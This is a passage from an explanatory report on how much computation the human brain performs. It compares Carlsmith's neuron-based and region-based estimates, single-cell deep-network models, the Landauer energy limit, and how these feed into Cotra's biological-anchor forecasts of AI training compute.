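Modelling choices matter far more. If a computer had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at one FLOP per update, at least 1,000 times the estimate from counting only spikes. Carlsmith shows how the method could also overestimate by applying it to a V100, an Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹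 FLOP/s, when the chip can do about 10¹⁴. Counting synapses could lead to the same mistake if groups of neurons work together to represent a single quantity.

### The cost of imitating one neuron

The mechanistic method also assumes that one FLOP/s figure, or at least one average, can be used for every neuron. This is much riskier than assuming uniform counts. If there are N_k neurons of type k, and imitating one takes c_k FLOP/s, the total is the sum of N_k × c_k over all types. A rare type can make up most of the total if its c_k is large enough.

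Carlsmith compares models of a neuron whose costs differ by eleven orders of magnitude.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Total for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the flow of ions through the cell membrane | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
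| Deep network that imitates a simulated layer 5 pyramidal cell | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| The detailed simulation of that cell | perhaps 10¹³ | perhaps 10²⁴ |

He thinks a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would already be more than the brain's abilities require. The much higher compute estimate for the deep network comes from work by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They simulated a rodent's layer 5 pyramidal cell in detail, sent it random spikes through 1,278 input channels, and trained neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes at each millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 units to do this accurately. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that four layers did nearly as well.

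For each millisecond of the cell's activity, the first layer performs about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps and the other six layers perform about 3.4 million. At two FLOPs per step, that is roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty comes from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that respond more strongly when the dendrite around them is already active. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed this effect from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

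Multiplying 2 × 10¹⁰ by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. This calculation treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, including the granule cells of the cerebellum. If only 5 per cent of the 16 billion cortical neurons needed such a network, a share assumed here for illustration, the total would fall to 8 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Modelling all the other neurons with Hodgkin–Huxley equations would add less than 1 per cent.

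The two totals differ by a factor of 125, while counts differ between regions by a factor of three. So if some neurons need this much compute, an estimate depends heavily on how far the figure for one cell applies to others.

The network's size is only an upper limit on how complex the cell is, because a better design might do the same job with fewer parameters. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) accepts this but suggests that the limit might be fairly tight. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* that it was loose, matching the same simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. A version that first adds up neighbouring inputs, as a branch of a dendrite does, needed about 8,000.

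Their model is much smaller because it has memory. It keeps about 20 internal quantities that fade over time, much as a real cell's voltage does, while the earlier network had to reprocess a long stretch of past input at every step. If the model uses each parameter once per millisecond, in one multiply-and-add, the larger version needs about 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell and the smaller about 1.6 × 10⁷. For 5 per cent of cortical neurons, the totals are about 8 × 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, both inside Carlsmith's range. For all 10¹¹ neurons in the brain, they are about 10¹⁹ and 1.6 × 10¹⁸, both outside it. Better design has reduced the compute estimate per cell by more than a hundredfold, but the brain-wide total still depends on how many neurons resemble the one the researchers chose.

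Carlsmith also describes a general argument that dendrites can't add very much to the compute a neuron needs. If adding each input takes one FLOP and deciding the output takes 10, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are instead divided among 10 dendritic branches, each of which adds up its 100 inputs and transforms the sum in another 10-FLOP step before passing it on, the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more such steps than it has inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold. If this is right, most differences in compute between cell types would be modest.

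However, the argument starts from a budget of one FLOP per input at every time step, while the main estimate counts only inputs that receive a spike. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets about one spike per millisecond. Updating 100 branches every millisecond would then take far more compute than handling the spikes, and could raise the total a hundredfold or more.

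### How complexity differs between cells

*What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a December 2024 preprint by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, builds on the Beniaguev method but keeps the size of the network fixed. They trained a three-layer network on each of 24 simulated pyramidal cells, 12 from rats and 12 from humans, with three per species from each of four groups of cortical layers. The worse the network predicted a cell's spikes, the more complex they considered the cell.

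They measured accuracy by the area under a curve, or AUC, which is 1 when the network ranks every millisecond that contains a spike above every millisecond that doesn't. They turned it into a Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2.

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. These averages correspond to AUCs about 0.0058 and 0.0028 below a perfect score, so the network's shortfall was roughly twice as large for the human cells.

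The ranking of layers by cell complexity also differed between the species. In rats, layer 5 cells were more complex than those in layers 2 and 3, though the difference was barely statistically significant. In humans, cells in layers 2 and 3 were more complex than those in layers 4 and 5. So the rodent layer 5 cell, which was the starting point for the figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, is a poor guide to which human cells are hardest to imitate.

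Individual cells vary too. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face where the researchers released their trained networks, lists every score from the final version of the study, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Human cells ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 and rat cells from 0.19 to 0.25, so every human cell scored as more complex than every rat cell. The three human cells from layer 6 scored 0.31, 0.33 and 0.40, a wider spread than the difference between the average scores of any two human layers. Three cells per layer are too few to establish a pattern.

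The scores can't be converted into FLOPs because every cell was imitated by a network of the same size. But they cast doubt on the idea that only a small share of cortical neurons takes a lot of computation to simulate. Human pyramidal cells from every layer tested were harder to imitate than any of the rat cells. If about four-fifths of the 16 billion cortical neurons needed a network as large as Beniaguev's, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 16 times the total if only 5 per cent did. With Spieler's smaller model, the same four-fifths would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

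To find the cause of the difference between the species, Aizenbud and colleagues also gave the human and rat cells the same rat-type synapses. The difference shrank but remained, so both shape and synapses matter. Of 58 measurements of the cells' shape, the total surface area of the dendrites best predicted complexity, accounting for 74 per cent of the variation. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, reports that the dendrites of human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 in rodents. The standard deviation among the human cells was 5.5 millimetres, so some human cells have dendrites no longer than those of typical rodent cells.

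Regional differences could therefore affect compute in a second way. If complexity increases with dendritic area across regions, as it does across species, the more branched pyramidal cells of the prefrontal cortex would take more compute to imitate than those of V1. Nobody has tested this with the index, because the 24 cells allow comparisons between layers and species but not between cortical areas.

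Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, review models in which a human pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 can produce about 25 separate electrical events in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Most of the models they review describe these human cells, and they say researchers still have to find out how far the results extend to other cell types. New models of human inhibitory, hippocampal and Purkinje cells are only a first step toward an answer.

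A neuron that is hard to imitate may still do little useful computation. Carlsmith points out that someone might need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a single layer 5 cell a task such as recognising handwritten digits. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) partly does this, using a simulated cortical pyramidal cell. Harder tasks drew on more of the dendrites' nonlinear mechanisms, and the cell performed much worse when the researchers removed these mechanisms or simplified its branches. This makes it more likely that dendrites do useful computation, but showing that the brain uses them this way would take experiments on living cells.

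Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), which announces a published study, suggests building AI from units as complex as biological neurons. But today's most capable AI systems use very simple units, so a machine can match many human abilities without copying what happens inside a neuron.

### The energy limit

Physics sets a ceiling on the brain's compute that doesn't depend on any model of a neuron. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Sandberg (2016) used a lower figure for the minimum energy and got 1.6 × 10²². If each FLOP in a program that matched the brain corresponded to at least one bit erased in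 the brain, the limit on bits erased per second would also be the limit on the brain's compute in FLOPs per second.

The calculation uses only the brain's power and temperature, so it would give the same answer if every cortical area had its own circuit, cell types and learning rule. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, partly because a physical process that uses little energy in the brain could take a lot of computation to simulate on a digital computer. But he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

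The ceiling also helps to judge the estimates based on single neurons. If the brain performed 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it would use 10⁻²⁰ joules per FLOP, only about three times the minimum for erasing a single bit. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum. At that efficiency, 20 watts would power only about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bit operations per second, even if the brain used all its energy on them. The deep network is therefore probably doing far more arithmetic than the neuron it models. This tighter limit falls inside Carlsmith's range, but unlike the ceiling, it assumes that the cells Laughlin measured are typical of the brain.

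## Can the cost of imitating one brain region be scaled up to the whole?

The mechanistic method leaves researchers guessing how much compute each neuron needs. The functional method avoids that guess by scaling up from a region whose job a computer can already do:

F = f × S / s,

where f is the compute that imitates the region, s is the size of the region and S is the size of the whole brain. Size can mean neurons, synapses, volume, weight or energy use, and the answer can depend heavily on which of these a researcher picks.

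### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known estimate of this kind. He started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million of its neurons, called ganglion cells, send its output to the brain, and each one reports differences in light over space or time in a small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared this with robot vision, where a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes

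10⁶ patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

He took the brain's volume to be about 100,000 times the retina's, which gave an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

A decade earlier, Moravec had estimated 10¹³ from the same retina figure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This change alone raised his estimate tenfold.

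Even the retina's weight is uncertain. Carlsmith notes that Moravec put it at 0.02 grams, while the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. At Sarpeshkar's weight, the brain is less than 4,000 times as heavy as the retina, and the total falls to about 4 × 10¹². The figure of 10⁹ is also incomplete because it covers only the detection of edges and movement. The retina can anticipate motion, signal when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapt to different light levels.

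### Volume or neurons?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to scaling from the retina to the brain by volume. He argued that the retina has to be flat to work, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same space. He preferred to scale by neuron count, putting the brain at 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina at 10⁸, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000.

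He concluded that Moravec's total might be 10 to 100 times too small. But his ratio is lower than Moravec's 100,000, so it implies a smaller total of 10¹² to 10¹³.

Moravec replied that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, since both use the same energy and materials. He therefore expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He agreed that the retina is not typical and said he would have used another structure if he had known one with a convincing computer equivalent. He thought his total could be too high, because vision is so important that the retina may be unusually efficient. It could also be too low, because the retina has to be transparent and the rest of the brain, without that constraint, may have evolved better solutions.

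Neither of them could show which basis was right. To do that, researchers would need good compute figures for at least two regions, to check whether the ratio between the figures matched the ratio of neurons, volumes or something else.

### Neural-network models of the retina

Later researchers trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes of individual ganglion cells, which is harder than detecting edges. Stephen Baccus's laboratory at Stanford built one of these networks. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), notes from an interview by the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, gives the compute for each layer. Every 10 milliseconds, the network processes the last 400 milliseconds of a 50-by-50-pixel film. The first layer uses 187 million FLOPs, the second about 10 million and the third about 11,000. At 100 steps a second, the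 total is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

The compute per ganglion cell depends on how many cells share the network, because an extra cell adds work only in the third layer. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, and with ten cells the network needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell. With 2,500 cells it needs about 9 × 10⁶ FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith used the larger group, rounded the figure to 10⁷, and got 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina's million ganglion cells. The smaller group would have given 2 × 10¹⁵. A second network, which Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells, gave an estimate of about 10¹⁴.

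Depending on the measure used, the brain is 1,000 to a million times as large as the retina, so these two figures give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Most of that range is above the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Carlsmith got from the mechanistic method.

Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low, partly because the networks may be wasteful. The Baccus network uses about twice as much compute as an EfficientNet-B2 classifying ten pictures a second, yet it does a much simpler job and handles only 2,500 pixels, compared with roughly 150,000 input values for a typical image classifier. The compute estimate for the whole retina is also 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's, and Carlsmith finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out could account for such a large gap.

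### What retina specialists think

Several retina specialists told Carlsmith that they were open to scaling up compute estimates from the retina to the whole brain. Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology thought the retina was no simpler than other neural circuits, since it probably has about a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), he was sympathetic to using the retina to set an upper limit on how hard the brain is to simulate. He expected human-level AI to need less compute, because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent one variable, which a computer need not copy.

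In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), Chichilnisky, of Stanford, called the retina "a very reasonable null hypothesis" for the brain. He didn't expect a big difference between the simplest and most complicated types of neuron, but he said the data were still incomplete even for the retina. His laboratory had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, and he still couldn't reproduce every spike in every condition.

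Baccus answered "maybe" when Carlsmith asked whether neurons in the cortex would take about as much compute as those in the retina, and he thought scaling by volume might work. He worried most about feedback. Signals in the retina flow mostly in one direction, while cortical areas constantly send signals back to each other, so the exact timing of spikes may matter more. If his network worked in steps of 1 millisecond and still covered 400 milliseconds, it would have to process ten times as many time points, ten times as often. Its first layer, which accounts for 95 per cent of the compute, would then need 100 times as much. Baccus expected modellers could find a simpler way to keep track of timing.

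### Kurzweil's pattern recognisers

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil applied the functional method to a module that he believes repeats across the cortex. He told Fortune, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), that the neocortex "all runs the same algorithm", in about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each. Each module learns to recognise one pattern. He estimated that imitating one cycle of one module takes about 3,000 calculations. At 100 cycles a second, the total is

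3 × 10⁸ modules × 3,000 calculations × 100 cycles per second = 9 × 10¹³,

or about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, the figure in his book *How to Create a Mind* (2012).

This estimate relies on uniform computation more directly than the others. If one module in ten needed 30 times as many calculations as each of the others, the total would be 3.9 times larger. The number of modules matters less, since replacing the 30 billion cortical neurons implied by Kurzweil's figures with 16 billion would roughly halve the total. The larger problem is that the module may not exist. A minicolumn of that size receives most of its connections from outside, so it is hard to treat as a separate unit with its own compute requirement.

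Sandberg's 1998 comments show how much an estimate depends on what the modeller counts. He also divided the cortex into groups of about 100 neurons, but he counted the signals between groups instead of the computation inside them. His 10⁸ groups, each linked to 1 per cent of the others, have 10¹⁴ links between them. At 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, he got 10¹⁶ instructions per second, 100 times Kurzweil's figure. This result grows with the square of the number of groups, and the 30 billion cortical neurons he assumed would make 3 × 10⁸ groups and nine times as many links. The firing rates that Carlsmith prefers, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, would instead lower Sandberg's figure to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

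### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex. Networks trained to recognise objects learn some of the same features that V1 cells detect, and one such network predicted about half of the explainable variation in the firing of monkey V1 neurons.

Carlsmith began with EfficientNet-B2, a 2019 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. When allowed five guesses per photograph, it is about as accurate as a person. Processing ten photographs a second takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then adjusted this figure for the extra compute that fully human-level recognition would need and for the share of the brain that does this kind of work.

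In his middle case, the allowance is 100, which raises the compute to 10¹² FLOP/s. He assumed that the visual cortex devotes 1 per cent of its capacity to image classification and that it has 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ neurons, or 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's. The task therefore uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain:

10¹² / 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 10¹² / 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

His low case gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ and his high case 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

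The allowance is partly a guess. A factor of 10 would cover the finer detail that the eye sends to the brain. A factor of 100 is roughly the extra compute used by BiT-L, a larger network that handled unfamiliar photographs better. Carlsmith added another factor of 10 for the high case, and says he "pulled this number out of thin air". The estimate also depends on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and locates several objects in a picture, uses 300 times as much compute per picture as EfficientNet-B2. If Carlsmith had started from it and changed nothing else, his middle case would have been 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸.

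The share of a region's computing that a network imitates is even harder to estimate. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Recordings from 307 neurons in monkey V1 allow a rough check. In about half of the neurons, the picture on the screen explained a meaningful amount of the variation in firing, 28 per cent on average, and networks trained on object recognition could predict about half of that. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 gives 7 per cent for V1 as a whole. Carlsmith's high case assumes 1 per cent of V1, and using 7 per cent instead would lower that estimate to between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. But the share of a cell's activity that a network predicts is a poor measure of how much of the cell's computing serves the task.

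### Changing the neuron count and the scaling basis

The tenfold range in Carlsmith's middle case comes entirely from the number of neurons in the visual cortex. He doubts the upper figure of 10¹⁰ because it would be more than half of the neurons in the cortex.

The high case depends on the number of neurons in V1. A 1995 estimate gave 140 million per hemisphere, or about 3 × 10⁸ in total, while counts in chimpanzees suggest that the human figure could be up to ten times higher. With 3 × 10⁸ neurons, 1 per cent of V1 is 0.003 per cent of the brain and the estimate is 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With 3 × 10⁹ neurons, the estimate falls to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because the same network then represents a larger share of the brain. V1 has about 2.5 times as many neurons per square millimetre as other areas, so assuming average density there would overestimate the brain's compute by that factor.

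Carlsmith scaled up from the visual cortex using only neuron counts, but the same method works with weight, synapses or energy use. The cortex has about 19 per cent of the brain's neurons and, with the white matter beneath it, about 82 per cent of its weight. If neurons in the visual cortex are twice as dense as the cortical average, 10⁹ of them make up 6 per cent of cortical neurons, 3 per cent of the cortex's weight and 2.6 per cent of the brain's weight. The table compares the results in FLOP/s, assuming that nearly all synapses are in the cortex and equally dense throughout it, and that energy use is proportional to weight. It treats Moravec's instructions as FLOPs.

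| Scaling basis | Retina, from Moravec's 10⁹ | Retina, from the neural networks | Visual cortex, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| Volume or weight | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Energy | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |

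Scaling up to the whole brain by synapses instead of neurons raises the retina estimates a hundredfold but lowers the visual-cortex estimate about threefold. The retina estimates rise because retinal neurons have few synapses compared with the brain's average neuron, and the visual-cortex estimate falls because cortical neurons have many more synapses than the cerebellum's numerous granule cells. The choice between scaling methods matters much less for the visual cortex because most of the brain's weight is also cortex.

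### A region that is both specialised and typical

The functional method requires a brain region whose job is specific enough for engineers to reproduce, and which is similar enough to the rest of the brain that the compute needed to imitate it, per neuron or per gram, applies elsewhere. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

The retina's function is relatively easy to isolate, because the retina is the source of all visual input to the brain and information flows through it almost entirely one way. But it learns less than the brain does, has fewer connections and is under unusual physical constraints. The visual cortex is more like the rest of the cortex, but its function is harder to isolate. For example, a mouse's movements and its estimate of where it is in a virtual maze both affect activity in V1. Meister thinks neuroscientists' attempts to assign one function to each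 small region will fail, because the regions are so densely interconnected.

If every cortical area used the same algorithm, the compute needed per neuron to imitate one area would be a good guide to the others, but researchers would still have to work out what share of the area's capacity a task used. If areas specialise in different computations, as Marcus and colleagues suggested, their functions might be easier to isolate, but the compute needed to imitate one would be a poor guide to the rest.

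If the imitated region needs much more or less compute per neuron than the rest of the brain, the whole-brain estimate will be wrong by almost the same factor. Suppose a region has 1 per cent of the brain's neurons and takes f FLOP/s to imitate, and the other 99 per cent need ten times as much compute per neuron. Scaling up by neuron count gives 100f, but the true figure is 991f.

The compute needed per neuron could differ tenfold between regions, because pyramidal cells can have many more spines in the prefrontal cortex than in V1. This would add little to the overall uncertainty. Carlsmith's three visual-cortex cases together span 4.5 orders of magnitude. If that range covers two standard deviations either side of its midpoint, one standard deviation is 1.1 orders of magnitude. A possible tenfold error in either direction, also at two standard deviations, would widen the range by about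 10 per cent, and a hundredfold error would widen it by about a third.

A reliable method should give similar answers whichever region a researcher starts from. Carlsmith lists three more estimates. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, got 10¹² FLOP/s from a speech-recognition system and 10¹³ from a translation system. Kurzweil had earlier estimated 10¹⁴ calculations per second from a program that works out where sounds come from. Including the retina networks, the estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁰. Some of that spread may come from real differences in how much computation regions need, and some from bad guesses about a region's share of the brain, but the method can't separate the two.

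For these reasons, Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones, but he still finds the visual-cortex figures slightly informative. To get an estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from them, he would have to assume that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about 0.1 per cent of the compute needed to imitate 1 per cent of V1. He takes this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

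### Newer models of the visual cortex

The vision networks Carlsmith used all date from 2020 or earlier, and newer work improves the inputs to his estimate only a little. The MICrONS team, for example, trained an artificial network to predict how the mouse neurons it recorded respond to videos. Such a network could give a better figure for how much of the neurons' activity depends on what the animal sees. But its task is to predict the activity of mouse neurons, not to match human object recognition, so its compute would be as hard to interpret as the retina networks' compute. It also covers only visual areas, so it can't show whether their compute per neuron is typical of the cortex.

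Better image recognition doesn't solve the problem either. Many of today's leading AI systems process pictures and text in a single network, so it is hard to say which part of their compute corresponds to the visual cortex. A functional estimate also changes when engineers make their software more efficient. If a new network matched EfficientNet-B2 with a tenth of the compute, the estimate for the brain would fall tenfold, although the brain had not changed. Such an estimate is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much compute would be enough, but it is a poor measure of the brain itself.

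In 2026, Feyerabend and colleagues found longer dendrites in prefrontal neurons, which may make those neurons harder to imitate than neurons in V1. If so, estimates based on the visual cortex are probably too low.

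## How does the dispute affect estimates of training compute?

Forecasters need to estimate how much learning a system must do before it becomes useful, as well as how much compute it takes to run. Estimates of that learning based on biology range from one childhood to the whole of animal evolution. The dispute about the cortex is relevant to choosing among them because it concerns how much of human ability people learn during their lives and how much evolved beforehand.

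### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She made six estimates from different biological quantities and weighted each by her probability that the true requirement is roughly in line with that estimate.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
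|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tries of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tries of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tries of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like running compute, with one parameter per byte of DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
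| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. Epoch AI's 2022 summary gives the short horizon 15 per cent and the long horizon 20, but Cotra's own text reverses the two figures.

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, so the choice of anchor matters far more than a threefold error in counting neurons.

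### Neural-network anchors

The three neural-network anchors carry 65 per cent of the weight. Cotra started with an artificial network that runs on about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Karnofsky explains that the extra factor leaves room for AI systems to be less efficient than brains. She then estimated how much practice such a network would need:

C = F × H × K × P^α

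Here C is training compute, F is running compute and P is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The network needs K × P^α tries, where K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from existing AI systems. H is the horizon, or how long one try must last before anyone can tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse.

Cotra's example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed that each try lasts an hour and that the model is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F = 10¹¹ FLOP/s and P = 3 × 10⁹. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ tries and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020.

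For the transformative model, she assumed one parameter for every 30 FLOP/s. A higher estimate of the brain's running compute, F, therefore raises training compute in two ways, because each second of practice takes more FLOPs and the larger network needs more practice. With α = 0.8, practice grows as F^0.8 and training compute as F^1.8. If researchers sampled an unrepresentative patch of cortex and F came out three times too high, the training estimate would be about seven times too high (3^1.8).

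A mistake about cell types could distort the estimates much more. Modelling 5 per cent of cortical neurons with Beniaguev's deep network gave 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 16,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. That would multiply training compute by almost 40 million and move the medium-horizon anchor to about 10⁴² FLOP, above the figure for all of evolution. Such a high result is more reason to doubt the FLOP/s figure than to expect training to need that much compute, and the brain's limited energy supply was already evidence against that figure.

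These anchors depend on uniform synapse counts because they use Carlsmith's synapse total, but they don't depend on a common wiring pattern or learning rule. If the counts are uneven, the anchors could be too high or too low, depending on whether the sampled tissue had more or fewer synapses than the rest of the brain.

Whether the cortex computes uniformly affects estimates of training compute less directly, through the horizon (the length of each try), which Cotra calls her biggest source of uncertainty. People learn new skills from far fewer examples than AI systems needed in 2020, and she thinks natural selection improved that ability over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. She therefore considers horizons of a year or more, since researchers searching for an equally good learner might need tries about as long as a generation. They could skip much of this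 search if the whole cortex used one learning rule that a person could write down, but they would have more to find if human learning depended on many separately evolved parts.

A few long tries can make up most of the total. If 1 per cent of tries lasted a year and the rest lasted seconds, the average try would last 3.7 days, about 10,000 times Cotra's typical short horizon. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious, and some expected the most important tasks to need only short tries.

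### One lifetime of learning

A person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach full productivity. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the raw lifetime figure is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra thought this was too low and multiplied it by about 1,000. AI systems were already using far more experience than a person gets. The language model GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had played StarCraft for about 10,000 lifetimes. Manufactured things also tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. Babies may also be born with "baked-in priors", such as a rough grasp of faces, language or physics, that an AI system would have to learn.

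She then lowered the probability she gave to requirements below 10²⁷ FLOP, because she expected that some company would already have trained a transformative model if so little compute were enough. This raised her median estimate from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor uses uniform counts only once, so a threefold error in running compute produces a threefold error in the anchor. The anchor depends much more on the assumption of uniform computation. If every area starts out as much the same learner, evolution only had to find the learning rule and its settings, and 10²⁴ FLOP covers most of the work behind an adult's abilities. If areas start with different structures suited to their jobs, natural selection did part of that work in earlier generations, and the lifetime anchor leaves it out.

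Byrnes explored the uniform case in *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021). He assumed for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally unlike deep learning, and that people can understand it and will work it out. Under those assumptions, he estimated at least a 25 per cent chance that training would cost less than $10 million.

Byrnes rejected Cotra's factor of 1,000. He argued that an algorithm like the brain's should need about as much data as a brain, so AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes would be irrelevant. He also thought the factor counted the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already includes the extra work of imitating neurons on a chip. At 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, a computer running at that speed draws 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Byrnes expected the true factor to be well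 below 1, since a programmer could replace a rhythm-generating circuit of 30 neurons with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

A uniform cortex would support only part of this argument, because all the areas could share a learning rule too intricate for anyone to write down. Byrnes accepts that researchers would then need an automated search, and that the algorithm it found might be very unlike the brain's and take a very different amount of compute. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP also excludes the compute for the experiments needed to find the rule.

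Cotra's 5 per cent weight limits how far someone who agrees with it should move on learning that the cortex is uniform. Let U be the claim that every area uses one learning rule, and let w₁ and w₀ be the weights the lifetime anchor deserves if U is true or false. Then

0.05 = P(U) × w₁ + (1 − P(U)) × w₀.

Someone who gives U a 50 per cent chance can't have a w₁ above 10 per cent, even if w₀ is zero. At a 20 per cent chance, w₁ can reach 25 per cent. Byrnes reaches a much higher weight because he also assumes that people can understand the rule and will find it.

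### What fits in the genome

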